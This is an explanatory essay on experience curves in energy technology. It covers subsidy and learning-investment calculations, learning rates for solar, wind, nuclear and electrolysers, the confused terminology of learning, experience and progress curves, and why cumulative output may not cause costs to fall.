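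The IEA brought the experience curve to energy ministries with a 2000 book by the Swedish professor Clas-Otto Wene. Governments had long paid for energy research, but the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had made it more urgent to put the results to use. Wene argued that subsidies for early sales were legitimate because prices would fall as producers and users gained experience, and that the curve could show how large the subsidies had to be.

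The simple curve has since become the most common way for large energy-economy models to represent technical change, according to *A review of learning rates for electricity supply technologies* (Rubin, Azevedo and colleagues, 2015). The models are still inaccurate, partly because their starting figures go out of date so quickly. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 climate-economy models. For solar plants in 2040, 85 percent of the scenarios gave higher costs than Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast. Some projected less solar capacity in 2040 than the world already has. When Baumgärtner and Farmer replaced each scenario's starting cost with the actual US cost, only a quarter of the scenarios remained above that median.

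### The cost of reaching competitiveness

The extra money that buyers or taxpayers must spend until a new technology matches its rival is called the learning investment, or technology maturing cost. Suppose the technology costs C0 per kilowatt when the world has installed a total of X0, and its rival costs P. Setting the experience curve equal to P gives the capacity at which the two break even:

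X\* = X0 · (C0/P)^(1/b)

The learning investment is the area between the curve and the rival's price up to that point. Adding up the cost of every unit from X0 to X\*, and subtracting what the same capacity would have cost at price P, gives

S = C0 · X0 / (1 − b) · [(X\*/X0)^(1−b) − 1] − P · (X\* − X0)

McDonald and Schrattenholzer give an example in which the new technology costs $2,000 per kilowatt and the rival $1,000. Their results fit a starting point of 1 gigawatt (a million kilowatts), which is also the starting point in this table:

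| Learning rate | Capacity at break-even (gigawatts) | Total spending ($ billion) | Same capacity at the rival's price ($ billion) | Learning investment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 9.7 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 19 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 96 | 110 | 95 | 16 |
| 5% | 11,700 | 12,600 | 11,700 | 930 |

Halving the learning rate from 20 to 10 percent makes the subsidy needed to launch the technology more than seven times as large, and halving it again to 5 percent multiplies that larger subsidy by almost 60. At 20 percent, a government could reasonably treat the subsidy as an investment. Installations after the break-even point cost less than the rival, and if interest is ignored, these savings repay the $2.1 billion by the time capacity reaches 22 gigawatts. At 10 percent, the savings don't repay the subsidy until capacity reaches about 275 gigawatts.

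The example also assumes that the rival's cost stays constant. If competition drives it down to $800, the learning investment at a 20 percent rate doubles to $4.4 billion.

Taxpayers need not cover the whole sum. The IEA distinguishes the total support a technology needs from the share that must come from government budgets. Some customers will pay a high price because their alternatives are worse. The owner of a mountain hut, for example, might otherwise need a long power line. These purchases count towards cumulative output like any others.

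### Which learning rate to use

The result depends heavily on the choice of learning rate. McDonald and Schrattenholzer estimated rates from 26 data sets, most of them on energy technologies. The median was 16 to 17 percent, a little below the 19 to 20 percent in the studies of manufacturing firms collected by Dutton and Thomas. McDonald and Schrattenholzer suggested that modellers could start from such general figures when they lacked data on a particular technology. But individual rates ranged from minus 11 percent to well over 30 percent, and some of the fitted lines matched the data very poorly.

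Even when prices fit an experience curve very closely, the learning rate remains uncertain. World prices of solar modules from 1968 to 1998 lay almost exactly on a line with a 20 percent learning rate. But when McDonald and Schrattenholzer calculated the rate from every possible pair of years, most pairs ending in the last 15 years gave rates between 18 and 25 percent.

For wind power, the answer depends heavily on what goes on the vertical axis:

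| What falls | Place and period | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a turbine, per kilowatt, small turbines excluded | Denmark, 1982–1997 | 4% |
| Price of a turbine, per kilowatt, all sizes | Denmark, 1982–1997 | 8% |
| Cost of a wind power plant, per kilowatt | OECD countries, 1981–1995 | 17% |
| Cost of the electricity | European Union, 1980–1995 | 18% |
| Cost of the electricity | United States, 1985–1994 | 32% |

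The IEA has a sensible explanation for the gap between the first row and the last two. Turbine makers had little left to learn because they used parts that other industries had already perfected. Wind farm operators were doing something new, and got better at choosing sites, matching turbines to them and maintaining the machines. A subsidy calculation based on the turbine alone would have greatly underestimated how much the cost of electricity would fall.

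In 2015, Rubin and colleagues reviewed learning rates for 11 ways of generating electricity. Rates for the same technology still varied between studies, sometimes by a factor of ten, and differences in period, region or choice of variable did not readily explain the variation.

The IEA's solar curve fitted sixteen years of data well, but the price it forecast was several times too high. By 2020 the world had 713 gigawatts of solar capacity, for which the curve gives a price of 64 cents per watt in 1992 dollars, or more than a dollar in 2020 dollars. Another doubling of capacity would lower that price by only 18 percent. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, the actual price in 2023 was about 26 cents per watt in 2020 dollars.

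Technologies that nobody has built yet have no cost record, so analysts have to take a learning rate from something else. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, describe learning models for fusion power as poorly constrained for this reason. They cite industry estimates of $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour for the first commercial plants and $60 to $100 for later ones, with the lower range depending on learning that has not started.

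### Research spending and the fall in solar costs

One way to make the curve more realistic is to add a second cause. A two-factor curve includes research as well as production:

C = C1 · X^(−b) · K^(−c)

K is the stock of knowledge that research has built up, and c measures how strongly it lowers cost. Analysts usually estimate K from research spending:

K(t) = (1 − δ) · K(t−1) + R(t−m)

R is research spending m years earlier, because research takes time to have an effect, and δ is the share of old knowledge that goes out of date each year. The learning-by-doing rate is 1 − 2^(−b), and the equivalent rate for research, often called learning by searching, is 1 − 2^(−c).

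Suppose both rates are 10 percent and production and knowledge always double together. Each time they double, cost falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of what it was, so an analyst who ignores research will find a learning rate of 19 percent. A government that pays for more sales but not more research will get only a 10 percent reduction for each doubling of production. In the example above, that lower rate raises the bill from roughly $2 billion to $16 billion.

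The effect of research, the second factor, is hard to measure. Production and research tend to grow together, so a statistical fit can attribute the fall in costs to them in many different proportions. Research depends partly on production, because firms pay for it out of sales. Companies also publish little about their research spending.

Nemet (2005), in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model*, reported that the cost of solar modules had fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since the 1950s. To avoid the statistical problem, Nemet built a simple engineering model of a module's cost and estimated how much each physical change had contributed. Between 1980 and 2001, larger factories accounted for 43 percent of the fall, more efficient modules for 30 percent and cheaper silicon for 12 percent.

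In a second paper, Nemet (2006) found that learning by doing accounted "only weakly" for these changes. Companies built larger factories because they expected more demand. Universities, which had no production lines to learn from, made most of the advances in laboratory efficiency. Much of the saving on silicon came from the computer chip industry, which bought far more of it than solar manufacturers did.

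Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, extended the period to 2012 and separated measurable changes in the module or factory from the activities behind them. Among the measurable changes, higher efficiency contributed most, at almost 25 percent of the fall in cost, because a module that produces more power spreads the cost of its glass, frame and labour over more watts. Among the activities, public and private research contributed most over the whole period, and economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing contributed less than either.

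Deciding which activity caused a change takes judgement, since an engineer who improves a cell may draw on both research and factory experience. Still, both studies suggest that practice was not the main cause. Kavlak and her colleagues nevertheless concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key part by giving companies a reason to pay for research and build large factories. The IEA's advice to support sales may therefore have been right for solar power, even though it was based on a curve that overstated the effect of experience.

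### Nuclear power and rising costs

Nuclear power shows that a technology can also become more expensive as the world builds more of it. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) use it as their example of negative learning, with costs that have risen globally over time. McDonald and Schrattenholzer's collection, however, lists a positive learning rate of 5.8 percent for nuclear power in OECD countries between 1975 and 1993. Because these estimates disagree on whether costs rise or fall with experience, they are a poor basis for forecasting the cost of the next reactor.

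Part of the trouble is that reactors changed over time. Later plants had to meet stricter safety rules, so each kilowatt of capacity required more equipment and inspection. Similarly, McNerney and colleagues attribute the rise in coal plants' construction costs after 1970 at least partly to pollution controls. On a curve of cost per kilowatt, spending on cleaner air or a lower risk of accidents looks like a loss of efficiency.

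South Korea is the main exception to the rise in nuclear construction costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose rapidly in the United States and much less in many other countries, but fell in South Korea. A common explanation is that largely the same South Korean organisations built a few standard designs repeatedly. The figures exclude interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delays, which hurt American projects badly.

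If that explanation is right, the world total is the wrong number for the horizontal axis. A South Korean crew learns from the last South Korean reactor but learns little from a reactor built abroad to a different design and under different rules, so adding all reactors together hides the learning that did take place.

### Solar and wind costs, part by part

A component curve gives each part of a technology its own rate and, if necessary, its own kind of experience. For a solar plant with bought-in modules and local installation, it might be

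C = M · (G/G0)^(−m) + J · (H/H0)^(−j)

M and J are today's costs of the modules and of the installation. G is cumulative world output of modules, H is the capacity that local firms have installed, and G0 and H0 are their present values. The exponents m and j set how fast each cost falls. Like a factory's total of assembly and machining hours, the sum does not follow a straight line if the two parts improve at different rates.

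Baumgärtner and Farmer applied this idea to solar and onshore wind power, with about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. They started from the cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime:

cost per megawatt-hour = (I · r + O) / Y

I is the investment per kilowatt, r is the share of that investment that lenders and owners must get back each year, O is the yearly running cost per kilowatt, and Y is the electricity that each kilowatt produces in a year. If a plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt, r is 8 percent, O is $10 and Y is 1.5 megawatt-hours, its electricity costs (80 + 10) / 1.5 = $60 per megawatt-hour.

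They then split the investment into the main equipment and the balance of system, the industry's term for everything else, including installation, cabling and permits.

| | Main equipment | Balance of system | Forecast for 2050 ($ per megawatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | Falls 12% a year | Falls 12% a year | 8 |
| Onshore wind | Falls 4% a year | No long-term fall | 43, approaching a floor of about 35 |

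A cost that falls 12 percent a year halves in about five and a half years, while one that falls 4 percent a year takes 17. But the balance of system matters more for the wind forecast than the slow progress of turbines, because its cost would remain even if turbines were free. The price of coal sets a similar floor under the cost of coal power.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's explanation is that panels have stayed about the same size, so crews can repeat the same simple job on ever larger sites. Turbine makers cut the cost per kilowatt by building bigger machines, which are harder to transport and erect. If they are right, some of the progress in turbines only moved costs from manufacturing to installation.

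The estimate of the floor is somewhat uncertain because few sources report wind installation costs directly. Baumgärtner and Farmer instead took the total investment and subtracted the turbine price from about a year and a half earlier. Any error in the turbine price therefore becomes an error in the estimated installation cost, although the result held when they changed the time lag.

The $35 floor also applies to an average that includes many countries with expensive finance or modest winds. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new onshore wind farms in 2023 at about $33 per megawatt-hour, already below that floor. Its average gives most weight to countries that build a lot, especially China, and relies on developers' estimates of output, which Baumgärtner and Farmer found were often too high. Wind farms on good sites with cheap turbines and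 cheap loans can clearly produce electricity for less than $35 per megawatt-hour.

The solar forecast of $8 extends the yearly trend, which matches an experience curve only if installations keep growing at their recent pace. The forecasters doubt that they will. At that pace, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow down. With more plausible growth and a curve based on cumulative capacity, the solar forecast for 2050 rises to between $12 and $15. Solar power would still be much cheaper than wind in either case, though neither figure includes the storage needed after dark.

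One of their side calculations is misleading. Solar electricity has become about 10,000 times cheaper since 1957, and they credit China with only 0.05 percent of that decline. This is roughly correct in dollars, because nearly all of the dollar decline came while solar power was still extremely expensive. They also estimate that Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as those in protected markets. On the logarithmic scale that experience curves use, that sixfold difference is almost a fifth of the 10,000-fold decline, and it is the part that made solar power competitive.

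### Local and global learning

A country that considers subsidising solar power would like to know whether its own installations will lower its costs, or whether it could wait for others to do the work. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested this on the balance of system, where local experience should matter most. Converted into learning rates, their results are:

| Experience included in the equation | Fall per doubling of national capacity | Fall per doubling of world capacity |
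|---|---|---|
| National only | 19% | |
| World only | | 22% |
| Both | 11% | 12% |

National and world experience each explain about 79 percent of the variation alone, and together they explain 82 percent. Because national and world capacity have grown side by side, the equation gives the two almost equal weight and cannot show which matters more.

The differences between countries are more informative, and they favour the view that countries learn from installations worldwide, with a delay. A country whose costs are unusually high or low tends to move back towards the world average, typically over five to seven years, and the gaps between countries have narrowed. If each country learned only from its own installations, national costs should drift apart, because some countries build faster than others. The narrowing may be partly an artefact of using one world price for modules when calculating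 every country's remaining costs.

For new technologies, analysts have to assume an answer. Atouife and Jenkins use electrolysers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity, to show how much depends on this assumption. The two main designs are alkaline electrolysers, which are old and use cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which are newer and need platinum and iridium. The water is split in the core of the machine, called the stack.

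They forecast the cost of a stack with

C(future) = C(now) · (future experience / present experience)^(−b)

and changed only whose output counts as experience. If both designs learn together, PEM stacks start with 24 gigawatts of experience, nearly all of it from alkaline machines in the chemical industry. If PEM stacks learn only from each other, they start with about 1 gigawatt. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the cost halves when experience grows 8.6-fold, which takes far longer from 24 gigawatts than from one. Cutting the cost of PEM stacks from $600 to $300 per kilowatt would take about $60 billion of spending on stacks in the first case and $3 billion in the second. These sums include the full price of the stacks, so they are not comparable with the learning investments calculated earlier, which count only the excess over a rival.

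A cut to $100 would take more than $890 billion if experience with either design lowers the cost of both, and $41 billion if each design's cost falls only with its own experience. PEM stacks remain more expensive than Western alkaline ones throughout the forecast if experience is shared, but eventually become cheaper if it is not.

The formula predicts a faster fall in the price of PEM stacks if their makers gained nothing from experience with alkaline ones, because it takes today's price as given and counts only doublings from there. If alkaline experience did help PEM makers, it has already lowered their starting price and will help little more. If it did not, they are near the beginning of their own curve, and the early doublings, which require the least production, are still ahead. The optimistic forecast therefore depends on PEM stacks being truly new, as well as on the borrowed learning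 rate of 20 percent.

The formula has a related weakness when Atouife and Jenkins use it to study trade barriers. They let Western and Chinese manufacturers learn separately, each from its own past output. Suppose each region has made half of the 1 gigawatt of PEM stacks so far. The table shows how much more production it would take to halve the cost:

| Who learns from whom | Experience at the start (gigawatts) | Further production needed (gigawatts) |
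|---|---|---|
| Both designs, worldwide | 24 | 183 of either design |
| PEM only, worldwide | 1 | 7.6 |
| PEM only, each region from its own past and future output | 0.5 each | 3.8 each, or 7.6 in all |
| PEM only, regions share the past but not the future | 1 each | 7.6 each, or 15.2 in all |

In the third row, splitting the industry in two doesn't increase the production needed, because half the experience takes only half the production to double. This can't be a good description of a trade war that starts now, because engineers in both regions would keep what they had already learned from each other and lose only the benefit of future exchange. In the last row, which describes that situation, the split doubles the production needed. Atouife and Jenkins are probably right that barriers slow the fall in costs, but their formula can fail to show this effect.

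The stack also accounts for less than half of the investment. The rest goes into pumps, compressors and other supporting equipment, and into design, permits and construction. Atouife and Jenkins assume a learning rate of 10 percent for these other costs and again compare local with global learning. The choice between the two changes the forecast for the United States in 2030 by about $215 per kilowatt. Combined with the uncertainty about stacks, it changes the estimated cost of hydrogen there by up to 75 cents per kilogram, while hydrogen from natural gas costs about a dollar per kilogram. In China the choice makes almost no difference, because these other costs are already low.

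Atouife and Jenkins see good arguments for both local and worldwide learning. A construction crew's skill and a local authority's familiarity with permits do not transfer easily to other places, but a supplier can ship a complete standard plant anywhere, so buyers everywhere can benefit from its experience. Atouife and Jenkins therefore also test a mixture, in which supporting equipment improves with world output and construction with local output. This seems the most plausible of their assumptions, and it gives governments something to influence, since standard designs would shift more of the cost to equipment that improves with world output.

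The answer matters most for poorer countries. German buyers paid high prices for early solar modules, and later buyers elsewhere benefited. If most of the cost of a hydrogen plant falls only with local practice, a country that waits for richer ones to build first will get cheaper stacks but still pay high prices for its own first plants, often with more expensive loans.

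## How far the three terms can be told apart in use

Energy analysts often plot an experience curve and report its slope as a learning rate, using two of the three terms for the same line. Several writers have proposed rules for telling the terms apart, but the rules conflict, and some common kinds of data get a different name under each rule.

### The rules that writers have proposed

One rule separates the terms by the size of the group that gains the experience. The consultancy Strategos uses "learning" for individuals and groups, and "experience" for factories, companies and whole industries. The rule gives "progress curve" no separate meaning.

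Clas-Otto Wene, who wrote the IEA's book on experience curves, distinguishes them from learning curves by the inputs they measure. The blog post *As TV Smith sings, The Future Used to Be Better* quotes a 2008 passage in which Wene credits the distinction to BCG. An experience curve compares performance with all the inputs a producer buys, usually added up in money, while a learning curve compares it with a single input, such as hours. Wene adds the familiar warning that a producer measured by a single input can seem to improve by using more of another.

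The labour hours of a single factory therefore follow an experience curve under the first rule and a learning curve under Wene's.

McGraw Hill's *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook, uses "learning curve" for every case but distinguishes individual from organisational learning. Individual learning comes from people repeating a process. Organisational learning also includes changes in administration, equipment and product design. The distinction makes sense, but an analyst who has only a plant's total hours can't apply it, because both kinds of learning lower that total.

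McNerney and colleagues use "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, and reserve "Wright's law" for the hypothesis that the plot follows a power law. This distinction is useful for American coal plants, whose construction cost fell until 1970 and then rose. In these terms, the plants have an experience curve that departs from Wright's law. If the power law were part of the definition, they would have no experience curve after 1970.

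The label "Wright's law" covers more than Wright proposed. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, his conjecture concerned a given model of airplane built in a given factory. A country's coal plants, by contrast, come from many builders and have changed greatly in design.

### What each name takes for granted

Mishina treats the three terms as names for one phenomenon, with "learning curve" emphasising the process, "experience curve" the cause and "progress function" the outcome.

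This shows how much a writer assumes by choosing a name, but it can't be used to sort data, since every falling cost has a process, a cause and an outcome. "Learning" implies that somebody found a better way to work, and "experience" implies that past production brought the cost down. "Progress" implies only that the cost fell, so it is the safest of the three, and Colasuonno's reason for preferring it is similar. Even "progress" can be inaccurate, because costs occasionally rise as output accumulates.

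Learning can also reduce hours per unit without cumulative output being the cause. Mishina notes that if cumulative output is only a proxy for experience, elapsed time may be just as good a proxy. Engineers might work out improvements at the same pace whether the plant is busy or idle, which Mishina suggests calling "learning by thinking".

### One name for everything

Other writers see no need for separate names. Hirschmann called the learning curve "an underlying natural characteristic of organized activity" and compared it to the bell-shaped curve in statistics. The encyclopedia entry *Experience and Learning Curves* lists all three terms as names for the same competitive advantage, but then gives two of them different meanings.

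In a 2003 report for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research organisation, Goldberg and Touw used "learning" for any fall in unit production cost as a programme's output accumulates. They did so knowing that older works had limited the word to workers doing repetitive tasks faster or with fewer errors. Their examples of possible causes include redesigned processes, automation, cheaper suppliers and quantity discounts.

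This suits their purpose of estimating what military equipment will cost. An estimator can extend a line without knowing what produced it, as long as the same causes continue. But if part of the fall in cost came from quantity discounts, for example, a smaller order could push the cost back up, and the estimator would not know to expect this from the word "learning".

Morrison, in *Implementation as Learning*, adds "learning by doing" to the list of names for the same phenomenon. But that term names an explanation rather than a plot, and Morrison's own model shows why the two need separate names.

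In the model, a worker has about 35 hours a week to make 30 widgets. The old method yields one widget an hour and a new method yields half a widget. The worker can spend 10.6 hours a week on the new method and still just meet the target. Practice builds experience with the new method, but the worker forgets a twelfth of that experience each week. The worker starts with 127 hours of experience, so the amount forgotten each week exactly equals the amount gained through practice.

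With these figures, the tipping point is about 254 hours. A worker who gets beyond it, perhaps through extra training, becomes productive enough to use the new method more and more, and eventually drops the old one. A worker who does not reach it falls back to 127 hours. Until the first worker has switched completely, both make 30 widgets in the same 35 hours. Their hours per widget, plotted against cumulative output, form the same flat line, although one is gaining skill in the new method and the other is losing it.

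Machine learning has yet another use for the term, in which a "learning curve" plots a model's error against the amount of training data.

### A divided literature

At a workshop on factory size and efficiency in June 1979, the discussion kept returning to learning curves until Bela Gold asked, "Who learns what?" Cantley and Sahal (1980) tried to answer him in *Who Learns What?* The foreword to their report criticises the confusion over whether learning should be attributed to one production unit, the whole organisation or the industry. They also quote David's warning, made ten years earlier, that applying "learning by doing" to many producers at once creates "worrisome ambiguities about exactly what is being 'learned' and by whom".

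The 1984 history by Dutton and two colleagues suggests one reason why the confusion lasted. It follows the progress function over sixty years, from airplane factories after the First World War to the management consultants who made it popular. They also analysed many studies statistically. Dutton and Thomas's review of the same year covered more than 200 studies from industrial engineering, economics and management.

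The history concludes that research on the subject had become "balkanized by academic discipline". Applied researchers often ignored the conditions that the leading theoretical studies had attached to the curve. A manager who read only the applied work could easily have learned a simple rule without learning when it might fail.

The works that the history cites don't show each discipline settling on its own name. Among economists, Werner Hirsch and Walter Oi wrote about "progress functions", while A. M. Spence wrote about "the learning curve". Conway and Schultz used Hirsch's term in an industrial engineering journal. A reader who searches for only one of the names will therefore miss relevant work even within a single field.

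Dutton and colleagues used the term "progress function" for all these studies but sorted them by whose performance they measured. Some covered individuals or work groups, some a process, product, plant or firm, and others whole industries. For their sample of cost data they used only firm-level field studies, a small fraction of the total. This was sensible, because averaging all the studies would have combined results for typists with results for steelworks.

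### Three questions in place of three names

Since the names are so unreliable, a reader can learn more about a curve by asking three questions:

1. Whose experience does the horizontal axis count?
2. What falls on the vertical axis?
3. What else was free to change while output accumulated?

The first question includes the choice of unit. McNerney and colleagues plotted the construction cost of coal plants against both the number of generating units built and their total capacity. A 500-megawatt unit counts the same as a 50-megawatt one on the first plot and ten times as much on the second.

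Of the three questions, authors most often leave the third unanswered. In a psychologist's experiment, very little changes except the amount of practice. Henderson, by contrast, considered the replacement of labour with capital characteristic of the experience curve. He observed that costs did not fall as expected in companies that limited investment by demanding a high return on it. His curve therefore describes firms that keep buying equipment, and using it to predict the costs of a firm that has stopped is a mistake.

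The table shows what different rules would call three awkward cases.

| Rule | A plant's labour hours after all its staff have changed | A firm's unit cost after its bought-in parts get cheaper | A world price after new firms enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate names for person, plant or firm, and industry | Progress curve | Progress curve | Experience curve |
| "Experience" for anything larger than a work group (Strategos) | Experience curve | Experience curve | Experience curve |
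| "Learning" for one input, "experience" for all (Wene) | Learning curve | Experience curve | Neither, unless the price stands in for cost |
| "Learning" only for workers' practice (older narrow sense) | A new learning curve for the new staff | No name | No name |
| "Learning" for any fall in unit production cost (Goldberg and Touw) | Learning curve | Learning curve | No name, unless costs fell too |

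### A plant with an entirely new staff

Suppose a plant's first unit took 100 hours and, following an 80 percent curve, its hundredth took about 23. An entirely new staff then builds unit 101. That unit will take about 100 hours again if the old staff held all the knowledge, but about 23 if they held none of it, and later units will continue along the same curve in that second case.

A result of 40 hours would be harder to name. Unit 17 took 40 hours on the original curve, so the plant would have kept the equivalent of 16 of its 100 units of experience, and the new staff would be starting from there. An analyst using the narrow sense of "learning" should start a new curve and credit the newcomers with those 16 units, while an analyst measuring the plant would continue the old curve and show a jump from 23 hours to 40.

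Cantley and Sahal's classification helps explain where the 16 units' worth of experience was stored. They say an organisation can store what it has learned in people, on paper or in its physical plant. With the people gone, the new staff must have relied on things like drawings, written procedures and tools. Cantley and Sahal also think know-how can be stored only to a limited extent, because learning depends on practice. If they are right, a plant that loses everyone at once will nearly always show some jump.

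### Cheaper parts from a supplier

A firm's product might cost $100, of which $60 goes on bought-in parts and $40 on the firm's own work. If the price of the parts drops by a quarter, the product costs $85, even though nothing has changed inside the factory and its labour hours stay the same. Goldberg and Touw would count the whole $15 saving as learning, while an analyst who applied the experience curve strictly, to value added alone, would count none of it.

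The answer to the first question depends on why the parts got cheaper. The supplier may have improved with practice, in which case the supplier's output belongs on the horizontal axis. The firm may have earned a discount by placing a larger order, which is an economy of scale. Or a raw material may have become cheaper for reasons unrelated to either company.

Savings on raw materials are the least likely to last. McNerney and colleagues argue that the price of a freely traded commodity should change roughly at random, because speculators would exploit any predictable trend. They note that higher silicon prices raised the cost of solar cells in 2005 and 2006. On a curve of total cost, such a rise looks the same as one caused by manufacturers forgetting what they had learned.

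Labour hours have the opposite weakness, since a firm can reduce them by buying parts that it used to make. The B-17 figures include the hours of Boeing's subcontractors, which limits this problem but means that even this well-known curve for a single plant partly measures work done at other companies. The curve leaves out the engines and armament, which the government supplied.

### A world price after new firms enter

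Suppose every maker of a battery has a unit cost of $8 and sells at $12. New firms with the same cost enter the market, and competition forces the price down to $9. If the world's cumulative output doubles in the meantime, a chart of prices shows a learning rate of 25 percent, although the unit cost is still $8.

In this chart, the horizontal axis shows the output of every firm in the world, the vertical axis includes profit, and the number of competitors could change. Many energy analysts would call it an experience curve, which is harmless if the name refers only to the plot. In Mishina's terms, though, the name also suggests a cause, but the cause in this example was competition.

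The battery makers have shown no learning, even in Goldberg and Touw's broad sense, because their production cost has not fallen. But a company that builds electric bicycles now pays $3 less for each battery, and Goldberg and Touw count cheaper supplies as learning. The price cut that reduced the battery makers' profit would therefore appear as learning on the bicycle maker's cost curve.

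## Whether cumulative production causes costs to fall

A government that subsidises solar panels to bring down their cost assumes that producing extra panels causes later ones to cost less. A downward-sloping straight line on a logarithmic plot of cost against cumulative output shows that cost was lower when cumulative output was higher. This can happen for several reasons, so the line doesn't establish that the extra production caused the fall in cost.

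In their study of wartime production, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe three difficulties in determining whether cumulative production lowers costs. Cheaper products sell better, so falling costs may raise output rather than the other way round. Costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as discoveries in other industries, which a plot of cost against output leaves out. Analysts can try to allow for these by adding time to the equation, but cumulative output usually rises so steadily with time that the data barely show how much of the fall in costs is due to each.

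*How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, shows how falling costs can produce the curve on their own. In its example, the cost of solar panels drops by 20 percent every two years, however many panels the industry makes, and each 20 percent cut in price doubles sales.

| Year | Cost (1976 = 100) | Sales per two years (megawatts) | Cumulative output (megawatts) |
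|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 80 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1980 | 64 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1982 | 51.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Costs can follow an 80 percent curve perfectly even if experience has no effect on them. In that case, if a government bought enough panels to double cumulative production overnight, the cost of a panel would not change.

### Sahal's identity

Sales do not even have to respond to the price. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that a power law appears whenever cost falls and cumulative output grows at constant rates, whatever the reasons. If cost C falls at rate m and cumulative output X grows at rate g, then after t years

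C = C0 · e^(−mt) and X = X0 · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for time gives t = ln(X/X0) / g. Putting this into the first gives

C = C0 · (X/X0)^(−m/g)

This is the experience curve, with b = m/g.

Suppose annual and cumulative output both grow by 30 percent a year, while cost falls by 10 percent a year for reasons unrelated to output. The continuous rate of cost decline, m, is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the continuous growth rate of cumulative output, g, is ln 1.3, or 0.262. The experience curve's exponent, b, is m/g, or 0.402, so a plot of cost against cumulative output shows cost falling by about 24 percent with each doubling, which is the learning rate.

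As long as both trends continue, it makes no difference to a forecast whether time or experience lowers the cost. It matters a great deal once growth slows. The table gives the cost after ten more years, as a share of today's:

| What happens to production | Growth of the cumulative total over ten years | Cost if only time matters | Cost if only experience matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output keeps growing by 30% a year | 13.8-fold | 35% | 35% |
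| Output stays at its present level | 3.3-fold | 35% | 62% |
| The cumulative total grows by 5% a year | 1.6-fold | 35% | 82% |

The last row is an extreme case, because yearly output would have to drop by almost four fifths at the start. But even if output only levels off, the two forecasts soon differ widely.

Real data follow the identity closely. In the solar module data of Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, m is 0.121 and g is 0.318. Dividing m by g gives 0.38, the same value as fitting an experience curve directly. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found a similarly close match across 62 technologies.

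The identity can also produce implausibly high learning rates when output grows slowly. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues include milk, using a measure of performance in place of cost. That measure improved by 2 percent a year while cumulative output grew by 0.7 percent, so the fitted exponent is 2.6 and the learning rate is 83 percent. The rate is high partly because they estimate how much milk farmers had produced before the records began, and including this amount makes the cumulative total grow more slowly. Few people would expect milk to become five sixths cheaper because farmers had doubled the amount ever produced. Better breeding and feed are likelier explanations for the improvement.

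Cumulative output is hard to separate from time because adding up production smooths out its ups and downs. If output grows at an average rate g but fluctuates from year to year, the growth of the cumulative total fluctuates less, by a factor of roughly

√tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10 percent growth a year, this is about 0.22. For primary aluminium, the yearly growth rate of output had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points, but that of the cumulative total had one of only 4. An analyst who wants to know what happens to cost when experience stops growing will find few such years in data like these.

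### Nordhaus's model of the bias

In practice, experience and other causes probably both lower costs. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what an ordinary experience curve would then measure. The model has two equations, one for the yearly fall in cost, f, and one for the yearly growth of output, g:

f = h + b · g

g = z + ε · f

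Here b is the true effect of experience, and h is the progress that would happen without any. Demand grows at rate z because of rising population and income, and ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Prices move in line with costs, and cumulative output grows at the same rate as output. Solving the two equations gives

f = (h + b · z) / (1 − ε · b)

g = (z + ε · h) / (1 − ε · b)

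The slope that an analyst would measure on the plot, β, is f divided by g:

β = (h + b · z) / (z + ε · h)

In a workshop summary with the same title, Nordhaus (2011) gives an example in which h is 1 percent, z is 4 percent and ε is 1. If experience has no effect, β is still 0.2, which gives an apparent learning rate of 13 percent. If the true b is 0.25, a learning rate of 16 percent, β is 0.4 and the apparent rate is 24 percent.

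The size of the error is

β − b = h · (1 − ε · b) / (z + ε · h)

This is zero only if h is zero. If h is not zero and ε · b is below 1, the plot overstates the effect of experience. If ε · b is above 1, the model has no steady growth, because each price cut would raise sales enough to cause an even larger cut.

When h is zero, β equals b however strongly buyers respond to the price, so in this model their response alone does not cause the error. When z is zero but h is not, b drops out of the formula and β is simply 1/ε. The plot then measures how buyers respond to prices and contains no information about experience. This happened in the solar example above, where sales doubled with each 20 percent price cut. That implies an ε of about 3.1, and 1/3.1 is 0.32, the exponent of an 80 percent curve.

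Nordhaus found that adding time to the equation, which should solve the problem in principle, gave implausible results. For American business as a whole from 1948 to 2007, the exponent was 0.28 without a time trend and 2.15 with one. Since productivity grew by about 1 percent a year, the second equation implies that the passage of time alone made the economy about 7 percent less productive every year. Nordhaus also estimated exponents for 34 industries with and without a time trend, and the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.009).

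Random disturbances to cost can also make experience appear to reduce it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a 2012 simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and persistent disturbances, and sales responded to price. Regressions of cost on experience still showed an effect of experience. A plausible reason is that a disturbance such as a few years of cheap materials would lower the price and raise sales, so cumulative output would rise above its trend while cost was below its trend.

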